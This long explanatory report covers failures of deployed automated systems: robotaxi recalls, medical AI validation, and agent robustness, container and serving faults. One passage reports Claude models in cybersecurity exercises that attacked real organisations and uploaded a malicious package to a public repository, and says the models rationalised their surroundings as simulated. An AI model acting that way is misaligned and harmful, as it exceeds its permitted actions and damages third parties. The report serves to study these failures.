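Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, applied the bound for failure-free tests to driving, with each mile as one test. People in the United States died in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

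3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20 percent would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles, and the same hundred cars would need 400 years.

Fleets are now much larger. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in American cities and had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. However, the 275 million miles have to be free of deaths, and in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. If that crash counts against Waymo, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo has also changed its software many times,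 so no single version has driven close to the full distance.

Less severe crashes are common enough for a firmer comparison. Waymo counts crashes whoever was at fault and compares them with police records of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
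| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo calculates these figures itself, but it uses public crash reports and a method from peer-reviewed papers. The latest paper on Waymo's list, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. It found 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries and 96 percent fewer crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. In the any-injury row, Waymo raises the human rate because about 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 percent, rather than 82. The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169.

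The figures for human drivers leave out freeways, and the cities in the comparison get little snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The data are good evidence for ordinary city streets, but they cannot show how the cars handle a closed freeway lane or a situation that occurs once in several years.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

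On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights at major intersections. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation before it crosses. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the cars waiting for a reply added to the congestion.

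This can happen quickly. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive five. During a power cut, 60 arrive every minute for ten minutes. By then 400 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 20 minutes, blocking a lane. A small team can normally support a large fleet because the cars need help at different times, but in a power cut they all need it at once. Microsoft's gateway servers had the same weakness, since spare machines could not protect against a problem that all the machines shared.

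Some of the robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, suggested that clearing such a jam could require moving particular cars first, which is hard if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately. Waymo paused its service and returned the cars to their depots in waves. It then began sending the cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. This reduces requests to remote staff, but it also removes a check in some uncertain cases.

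### Recalls that did not end the problem

When Waymo recalls its cars, it usually updates their software or restricts where they drive. Several of its recalls since late 2025 concern situations that are rare per mile driven, and some of the problems returned after the repair.

The longest series involves closed freeway lanes. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped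 freeway trips again, installed new software on the whole fleet in the second half of June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

At least eight more incidents occurred from 1 October to 6 November (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Waymo released another update on 6 November, and a few days later three cars entered lanes closed off with cones. California banned the cars from its freeways on 11 November. Before lifting the ban, the state wants proof that they can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere and recalled all of its driverless cars, 4,488 in total (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes and was still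 working on a remedy in late November (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*).

School buses caused similar trouble. American drivers must wait while a school bus flashes its red lights. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped correctly but set off again too early. Waymo had already updated every car when it filed that report. Claims Journal reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began to investigate whether the update had failed, because most of the known violations had happened after the update.

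A likely reason for such relapses is that developers repair learned software by retraining it with added examples of situations it got wrong. The examples come from closures that have already caused trouble, and the next road crew may set out its cones differently. This explanation is an inference, since the recall reports do not show which parts of Waymo's software are learned or exactly what the company changed. The relapses might also come from written rules that rank one hazard above another.

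Seven cars making the same mistake on the same day is also unlike human error. Every Waymo running the same software is likely to misread the same cones. Human drivers misread cones too, but they differ in experience and attention, so when one goes wrong, most of the drivers behind will probably not follow.

Police officers who direct traffic pose a harder problem, because the right response depends on what the officer intends. One of the two November recalls followed a collision involving a car that had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. In another case, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were weaving across a freeway to slow traffic. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes being confused by this manoeuvre as a newcomer to California, but staying behind the police.

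Waymo's most dependable remedy has been to narrow the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it lets its cars drive. In April 2026 an empty car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit and drove on at reduced speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by restricting driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding. But such a restriction depends on accurate weather data and maps. SFist (2026) reported that two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and because cars had driven into flooded areas.

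### A sepsis alarm that missed two thirds of cases

Hospitals have had similar experiences with models that looked accurate on their developers' data. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large American supplier of patient-record software, sold a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals used it before anyone outside the company had published a large test.

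*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. When comparing a patient who developed sepsis with one who did not, the model gave the first patient a higher score 63 percent of the time. Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent, and chance alone would give 50 percent. At the alarm threshold examined in the study, the model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alarm for 18 percent of all patients. Only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with about 7 percent of patients overall.

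The model's inputs included treatments and tests that doctors had ordered, so a high score could mean that a doctor already suspected sepsis. A later Michigan study by Kamran and colleagues (2024) supports this explanation. When they counted only scores from before doctors had shown signs of suspecting sepsis, which is when an alarm would help most, the model did about as well as chance.

Covid-19 then changed the mix of patients. Wong and colleagues counted the model's alerts at 24 hospitals in the spring of 2020 and found that they rose by 43 percent even though the number of patients fell by 35 percent. Severe covid can cause sepsis, so some of the extra alerts were probably correct, but there were so many alerts that the University of Michigan turned the alarm off.

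In 2022 Epic overhauled its sepsis model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it, according to the health news site STAT. Other sepsis software has done better. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied a system at five hospitals connected with Johns Hopkins University. Patients with sepsis died about 19 percent less often if a doctor or nurse confirmed the alert within three hours. The study did not assign patients at random, and staff who respond quickly to an alert may also give better care in other ways.

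### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Google developed a model that detects this damage in photographs of the eye, and it was over 90 percent accurate on earlier test images. In Thailand, patients often waited weeks for a specialist to examine their photographs, while the model took less than ten minutes.

Beede and colleagues at Google watched nurses use a deep learning system in 11 Thai clinics (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*, 2020). The system refused to judge 21 percent of the first 1,838 eye photographs because their quality was too low. Most clinics had no room they could darken, so many pictures were dim or blurred. Refusing a poor photograph is safer than guessing, but the clinics then had to send those patients to a specialist elsewhere, which could mean missing a day's work, and some nurses discouraged people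 from taking part. Slow internet connections caused further delays. A test on stored photographs would have revealed almost none of these problems.

The model was accurate, and the difficulty had been in fitting it into the clinics. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) tested it on more than 7,600 patients in the Thai national screening programme. It detected 91 percent of cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 85 percent for the specialists who reviewed the photographs, and it produced about the same share of false alarms.

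### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence in favour of learned software in medicine comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally examine each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one with AI. The software scored each examination for risk and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the examinations with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

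With AI, the radiologists found 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced their reading work by 44 percent.

Finding more cancers at screening is useful only if fewer women become ill later, so the researchers also counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers (338 against 262), but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93), a 12 percent drop small enough to be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers may have been ones that the next screening would have caught, and some may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm. The trial is strong evidence that AI can save radiologists' time without missing more cancers, but weaker evidence that it prevents serious illness.

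### Why some of these systems worked

The mammography software answered one question about one kind of image, taken by a standard procedure, while a car on a public road has to deal with whatever appears. But a narrow task was not enough in the Thai clinics, where the software also answered one question but the photographs were worse than expected. The sepsis model answered a single question too, but it relied on records that depended on how each hospital's doctors worked.

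These cases differ more clearly in whether the software was tried where it would be used. The Swedish researchers tested theirs within the screening programme, with the programme's radiologists, and compared the results with those radiologists' work without the software. Epic's model was already in wide use when Wong and colleagues tested it. The pattern is plausible, but the cases are too few and too different to measure the effect of such trials.

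People who can take over also matter, if they have the time. In Sweden, a radiologist looked at every mammogram, whatever the software's score, and the hospitals had planned for that work. In Michigan, doctors would have had to examine about eight patients flagged by the software to find one with sepsis. Waymo had staff ready to help in San Francisco, but only enough for the usual number of requests.

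A hospital can test a model with little effort by running it without acting on its alerts, then comparing the alerts with what happens to the patients. At the University of Michigan, 1,500 hospital stays, less than two weeks of admissions, would have included about 100 cases of sepsis. If the model had caught 33 of them, the hospital could have been 95 percent confident that the model's true detection rate was below 45 percent. Such a short test works because sepsis is common, but two weeks would be too short to detect a fault that appears once in 100 million miles of driving.

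## AI agents when their surroundings change

An AI agent may take dozens of steps on a single task, whereas the hospital software answered one question at a time. Each step relies on something about the computer the agent is using. Saving a file relies on having permission to write to the folder, and running a command relies on that command being installed and working in the usual way. People who give agents tasks rarely say whether these conditions hold, so the agent acts on whatever was normal in its training data.

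Such an assumption can fail without an error message. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had agents work as customer support staff in a simulated online shop for computer parts. One customer asked about graphics cards made by "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database stored as "VortexLabs". Three models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched for the brand with the space, found nothing and reported that the shop did not carry the cards. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the empty result and searched by product name instead. All four models date from 2025. One anecdote cannot show how often agents make this mistake.

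### Breaking one assumption at a time

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, measured how well agents recover when an assumption fails. Their software, AGNI, applies fault injection to the agent's assumptions. It takes a command-line task that an agent has already completed, identifies the conditions that success depended on, and changes the computer so that one of them no longer holds. The instructions and grading standards stay the same, and nobody tells the agent about the change.

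In one task, the agent has to start a server in the background, train a small model and register it with the server. Successful agents started the server with `nohup`, a command that keeps a program running after the user logs out. AGNI added a script with the same name where the computer would find it before the real command, and this script did not start the server. The server still worked if the agent started it without `nohup`.

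OpenAI's GPT-5.5 does the parts of the process that need a language model:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. If every attempt fails, AGNI drops the task.
2. GPT-5.5 reads the trajectories and lists the assumptions behind them. These concern what the agent expects to find, which tools it can use, what it has permission to do and how commands behave.
3. GPT-5.5 proposes changes that would break an assumption, builds the altered environment and writes a new solution for it.
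4. AGNI runs the old and new solutions in the altered environment. The new one has to pass and the old one has to fail.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times and has to succeed at least once. AGNI rejects the change if any attempt succeeded without adapting to it, or if any attempt cheated.

Singh and colleagues evaluated agents on 345 pairs of original and changed tasks, chosen to cover a range of difficulty and realism. Of these, 140 came from a collection called Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. The team used GPT-5.5 to judge realism, and it rated 72 percent of the changes as ones that engineers would recognise from real systems.

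### Results for seven models

Each model attempted every task five times. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, first on the original tasks and then on the changed ones.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
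| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

In all three sets, every model did worse on the changed tasks than on the originals. A high score on the original tasks did not guarantee a good recovery from the changes. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 5 points on the original tasks but trailed it by 12 points on the changed ones.

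The figures do not measure how often agents fail in everyday use, because AGNI keeps only changes that break the usual solution. If one task in 100 came with such a change, GPT-5.5's success rate on Endless Terminals would fall only from 97.0 to 96.8 percent. AGNI also leaves out many of the hardest changes, because GPT-5.5 had to solve each changed task at least once in eight attempts. A task that it could solve one time in twenty would pass that check only about a third of the time.

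Singh and colleagues did not test people, so some of the changes might also defeat a competent engineer. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a way to check this for tasks in a web browser. People and agents both do each task in its original and altered forms. The cost of the change to people is

ln T(altered) − ln T(original)

where T is the median time they take. If people need 66 seconds instead of 60, the cost is about 0.095, or roughly 10 percent more time. If the same change halved the agents' success rate, it would have exposed a weakness that people do not share.

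### Noticing a change and working out its cause

To find out how much of the loss came from not knowing about the change, Singh and colleagues repeated the Endless Terminals tests with instructions that described the change but not how to handle it. On average, the models regained 71.7 percent of the performance they had lost, with individual models regaining between 59.2 and 82.1 percent. Most of the difficulty was therefore in discovering and understanding the change, but more than a quarter of the loss remained even when the agents were told what had changed.

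Agents often noticed that something was wrong but failed to find a way around it. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok-4.20 each noticed a problem in about 80 percent of their attempts, according to labels that GPT-5.5 assigned to each step. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5 percent of attempts and found a way around it in 77.5 percent, compared with 55.3 and 47.1 percent for Grok-4.20. Grok-4.20 also repeated a method that had already failed in 40.7 percent of attempts, compared with 9.8 percent for GPT-5.5.

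The same model could work around an obstacle or fail to. In one attempt at the server task, GPT-5.4-mini read the server's log, identified `nohup` as the obstacle and started the server without it. In another, it kept trying commands that used `nohup` and never got the server running.

Agents that identified the cause of an obstacle were more likely to finish the task. When Grok-4.20 found a way around the obstacle, it completed the task 64 percent of the time if it had identified the cause and 20 percent if it had not. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 96 and 68 percent. Some of this difference may arise because changes that are easy to diagnose are also easy to overcome.

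Some changes produced no error. One task was to count the lines containing the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO in a set of log files. AGNI stored the files in a different text encoding, which put a zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary search found nothing. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 treated the zero counts as suspicious, but it repeated similar searches and then reported that the words did not occur. GPT-5.4-mini, a weaker model overall, examined the bytes in one of its attempts, identified the encoding and got the right counts.

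In another task, GPT-5.5 had to build a login service. AGNI had added a setting that made the finished program look for a missing file at startup. One attempt ended after GPT-5.5 built the program and checked that the program file existed. The program would not start, so it failed every test. In a second attempt, GPT-5.5 launched the program, read the error and corrected the database connection.

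Giving a model more time to reason before each action often helped. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on changed Endless Terminals tasks rose from 41.5 percent at its lowest reasoning setting to 61.9 percent at its highest. But Kimi-2.6's success rate was higher at its medium setting (74.7 percent) than at its highest (70.8 percent).

These tasks were short, with at most 32 rounds of commands, and each contained only one deliberate change. Agents can also persist with a failing approach on much longer tasks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to answer each of two research questions, and neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours.

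### Training on altered tasks

Singh and colleagues also tested whether training could make agents more adaptable. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on command-line tasks and rewarded it when it completed them. They then tested it on the Endless Terminals pairs, none of which it had seen in training:

| Training | Success on original tasks | Success on changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
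| 8,000 ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| The same tasks, with practice at predicting what the computer will print | 68.7% | 26.3% |
| 4,000 ordinary tasks and a changed version of each | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| The same pairs, with the model also stating the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% |

Ordinary training improved success on the original tasks much more than on the changed ones, so the gap between them grew from 29 to 46 points. Replacing half of the training tasks with changed versions nearly tripled success on the changed tasks without reducing it on the original ones. In the last version, the model labelled each command as carrying out the plan, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying, which improved results further.

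Prediction practice helped almost as much as practice on the changed tasks, even though the model had seen only ordinary tasks. A model that has learned what a command normally prints may be better at recognising an abnormal result, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

Directly rewarding behaviour that looks adaptive worked less well. One scheme gave the model extra credit for trying new fixes after a failure and a diagnosis. The model diagnosed or revised more often, but the share of its commands that failed rose from 17.0 to 41.2 percent, and its success on changed tasks fell to 25.1 percent.

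AGNI produced both the training changes and the test changes, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the kinds of change AGNI makes. The benefit was also much smaller on the harder TB-Lite tasks, where success under change was 5.0 percent with paired tasks and 2.7 percent with ordinary training.

### When the testers are wrong too

The AGNI tasks ran in isolated environments, where a false assumption could do no more than make the agent fail the task. In four incidents that Anthropic examined in September 2026, false assumptions led its Claude models to break into other organisations' systems. The models were taking part in cybersecurity exercises, and their instructions described a simulation with no internet access. The testers believed this too, but a configuration mistake had connected the exercises to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package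 to the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite clear evidence that they were real. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic first reported three of the incidents, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now considers the models' reasoning biased towards that conclusion and their behaviour reckless. Before release, Anthropic had never tested the models on a cybersecurity exercise that had mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its bounds. Anthropic's *Improving our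 alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access.

### Agents in disposable containers

An agent's surroundings also change during routine maintenance. Companies usually run agents in *containers*, packages that hold a program together with the files and settings it needs. Platforms such as Docker and Kubernetes often restart and replace containers, for example to install an update. Any files saved inside a replaced container are lost unless the developers have arranged to keep them elsewhere.

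Agent software often relies on saved state. LangGraph, a widely used toolkit for building agents, can remember conversations, pause a task until a person approves the next action, and resume interrupted work from saved progress. If the platform running the agent doesn't keep that state, the toolkit and the platform can fail together even though each works exactly as documented, just as the software in Jackson's lift could meet its specification while the car stopped in the wrong place.

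Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak (2026), in *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget*, compared the two sets of documentation and derived 14 guarantees that developers have to provide when they run such agents in containers. They then looked for these guarantees in the code and settings of 433 open-source agent systems. The table covers the systems that needed each guarantee and whose files gave enough evidence to judge:

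| What the developers should ensure | Systems | Systems without it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved conversations, paused tasks and memories survive a restart | 265 | 99 (37.4%) |
| The same information survives replacement of the container | 265 | 110 (41.5%) |
| The system has a way to resume interrupted background work | 61 | 54 (88.5%) |
| Rented computers and similar resources shut down even if the agent is killed | 22 | 14 (63.6%) |
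| LangGraph's server has time to finish its work before a forced stop | 8 | 8 (100%) |

The last problem comes from a conflict between two default settings. After receiving a signal to stop, LangGraph's server allows running tasks up to 180 seconds to finish, but Docker kills the program after 10 seconds. Docker therefore cuts off a task that needs another minute, even though the server's limit would allow it to finish.

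To check their predictions, Mastouri and colleagues ran 12 of the systems and restarted, replaced or killed them. Fourteen of the 16 violations they predicted caused failures. The other two did not because the system's ready-made container had safeguards that did not appear in its public files. All seven guarantees that they expected to hold and could test conclusively held. Hidden safeguards may make some of the percentages in the table too high, although the researchers counted a violation only when they found positive evidence of one.

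Resuming work can also cause a double charge. If the platform replaces a container after the agent has submitted an order but before the agent has recorded doing so, it may submit the order again when it resumes. When the researchers interrupted agents on two systems, the agents resumed 10 to 221 seconds later and resent the same request to their language model. On a third system, resending the original request after a forced stop also repeated an external action.

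Mastouri and colleagues searched the public histories of agent projects and found 122 repairs for failures caused by such events. Only two thirds of the repairs fully solved the problem. Thirteen were meant to let an agent finish its work before stopping, but 11 of those left the ten-second limit in place. The study covers one toolkit and public Python projects that had at least 10 stars on GitHub, so its percentages may not apply to commercial systems or other toolkits.

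### Faults in the software around the model

The container failures were mostly ordinary software faults, and a broader study found many more of this kind. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) collected 13,602 bug reports and fixes from 40 agent projects and sorted a sample of 385 faults into 34 types. The largest group, 155 faults, concerned infrastructure such as installation, compatibility and error handling. Another 86 concerned the agent's reasoning and control, which includes the connection to the language model and the rules for when to stop.

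The researchers identified 361 root causes. The most common, at 28.0 percent, was mismatched data formats. A language model produces loosely structured text, while the program that receives it may accept only one exact form. Another 21.9 percent came from *dependency drift*, in which a library that the agent software uses changes or stops supporting something. Dependency drift and unstable connections to language models and other outside services together accounted for 37 percent. In one case, OpenAI changed the software that programs use to call its models. A time-limit setting that the agent toolkit AutoGen relied on stopped working, and the agent's requests failed.

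In a survey of 145 practitioners, 83.8 percent said the study's list of faults covered those they had met. But the list comes from bug reports, which record what developers fix in code, so it may miss errors such as a model miscounting the lines in a log file. Of the 385 faults, 234 came from frameworks for building agents and only 37 from finished applications, which probably increases the share of installation and compatibility problems. The counts therefore cannot show whether the model or the software around it causes more failures for users.

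### How teams keep agents within bounds

Developers have responded to unreliable agents mainly by limiting what the agents can do. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and analysed the answers about 86 systems that were in production or on trial. Of the 60 respondents who said how many steps their agents could take before a person stepped in, 68 percent set the limit at ten or fewer, and 47 percent at fewer than five. The researchers found respondents mainly through professional networks and events, so the sample was not random. Even a random sample of 60 would leave a margin of error of about 12 percentage points on the 68 percent figure.

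A short limit helps because the chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps. If each step has a 1 percent chance of meeting a surprise that the agent handles badly, the agent completes 10 steps without such a mistake about 90 percent of the time, but 100 steps only about 37 percent of the time. With a check every ten steps, a mistake also spoils at most ten steps of work, as long as the person notices it. Someone who saw only the finished log summary, with its three zeros, might well have approved it.

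Teams also make the surroundings more predictable, much as Waymo restricts where its cars drive. Pan and colleagues interviewed the developers of 20 systems, 16 of which followed a sequence of tasks people had set in advance. One agent that investigated faults could read information from the production system but not change anything, so it wrote reports for engineers to act on. Other agents worked on a separate copy of the system, and software checked their changes before the changes reached the real one. Such limits prevent some failures but also stop agents from doing work they might have done well.

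The language model can change too. Some teams found that a newer model broke a process they had built around an older one, so they kept both models running. A model with a better average score can still break software that relies on a specific behavior of the old one.

The survey ended in October 2025, and developers now let some agents work alone for much longer. In the incidents that Anthropic examined, each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, although these runs were tests rather than commercial use.

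An agent that asks a person to approve an action also relies on the paused task still existing when the person replies. Mastouri and colleagues could judge whether a paused task would survive a restart in 56 systems that pause for human input. In 23 of them, the restart would erase the task.

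## Debugging language models and agents in service

When a chatbot or agent starts giving worse answers, the fault may lie in the ordinary software that runs the model, in the training that set its weights, or in one decision the agent made during a long run. These faults may look much the same to users. Developers first have to judge whether anything is wrong, since a language model gives some bad answers even when everything around it works normally.

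### Three bugs at once

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that the models' answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three separate faults in the software that served the models.

One fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version of the model, which could read a million tokens at once (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). From 5 August, about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to these servers and received worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers raised the share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so one person could get several poor answers in a row while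 another noticed nothing. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

On 25 August, engineers misconfigured one type of server. The error occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never have appeared at that point, so answers to English questions might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code might contain obvious errors.

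The remaining fault was a latent defect in the compiler for those servers, which an earlier workaround had hidden. To choose the next token, the software that runs Claude first finds the most probable candidates. In December 2024, engineers noticed that it sometimes lost the most probable one when the randomness was turned off, and they added the workaround. The cause was that some parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different candidates first. In late August 2025, the engineers corrected this and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. Without it, a fast, approximate method of finding the top candidates sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on how many requests the server was processing together.

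This was a Heisenbug in Gray's sense. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. The engineers confirmed the bug in the Haiku 3.5 model. They could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4, but they undid the change there too as a precaution.

Anthropic's regular evaluations missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches a good answer. The scores also varied too much from run to run. Suppose a model gets 80 percent of test questions right on the proper servers and 70 percent on the wrong ones. With 16 percent of requests misrouted, its average falls to 78.4 percent. Each test run would need nearly 12,000 questions for that drop to be three times the random error in comparing two runs. With 0.8 percent misrouted, each would need about 4.5 million. Comparing the two types of server directly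 would take only about 330 questions on each, but an engineer would have to suspect the routing first to think of doing so.

User reports were hard to interpret because the bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters, along with evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones. It also decided to run quality tests continuously on the production servers, where they can catch routing mistakes that tests elsewhere would miss.

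### Changes to the product around the model

Complaints about Claude Code returned in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes in the product, none of which altered a model's weights:

| Change | In effect | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default amount of reasoning | 4 March to 7 April | Less capable answers |
| Deletion of old reasoning after a break | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and usage limits that ran out sooner |
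| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

The company deliberately lowered the default reasoning setting because Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Internal tests had shown that a medium setting was much faster and only slightly less capable. Most users kept the new default, but many complained, and the company decided it had made the wrong trade-off.

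The code that deleted old reasoning contained an ordinary programming mistake. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can refer to its reasons for earlier edits. If a user left a session idle for over an hour, the software was supposed to delete the older reasoning once to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, it deleted older reasoning again at every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach.

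The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions resumed after a long break. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. They later ran their automatic code reviewer on the faulty change, with access to all the related code. It found the bug with Claude Opus 4.7 but not with the older Opus 4.6.

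The instruction to write less was a plain English sentence in the *system prompt*, the instructions sent to the model with every request. It limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. Delta debugging similarly removes parts of an input, but it checks for a crash rather than a change in score. One evaluation showed that the instruction lowered performance by 3 percent on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

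By then, some users felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses, and a senior executive at the chip maker AMD had called the tool unusable for complex engineering, Fortune (2026) reported. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an independent analysis by a user, Stella Laurenzo, of 6,852 session records containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first to editing it straight away. That fits the causes Anthropic gave, although the company's report does not confirm everything in the analysis. One commenter suspected that Anthropic's real reason for deleting old reasoning was to save money. Outsiders cannot settle such questions by measuring what the product does, because they cannot inspect the servers or the internal tests.

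These users at least saw the answers get worse. Another user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that when an agent runs as one stage of an automated process, nobody may notice a drop in quality until several tasks later.

Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers get. It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and changes that might make the model less capable will have a trial period and a gradual release. A gradual release will reveal a 3 percent drop only if someone runs an evaluation sensitive enough to measure it.

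### A reward that favoured goblins

Restoring the previous version of the software solved most of these problems. A fault in the weights is harder to undo, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) illustrates with a mostly harmless case. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent and of "gremlin" by 52 percent, usually in metaphors. With GPT-5.4 the habit became much more noticeable, and researchers looked for the cause in three steps:

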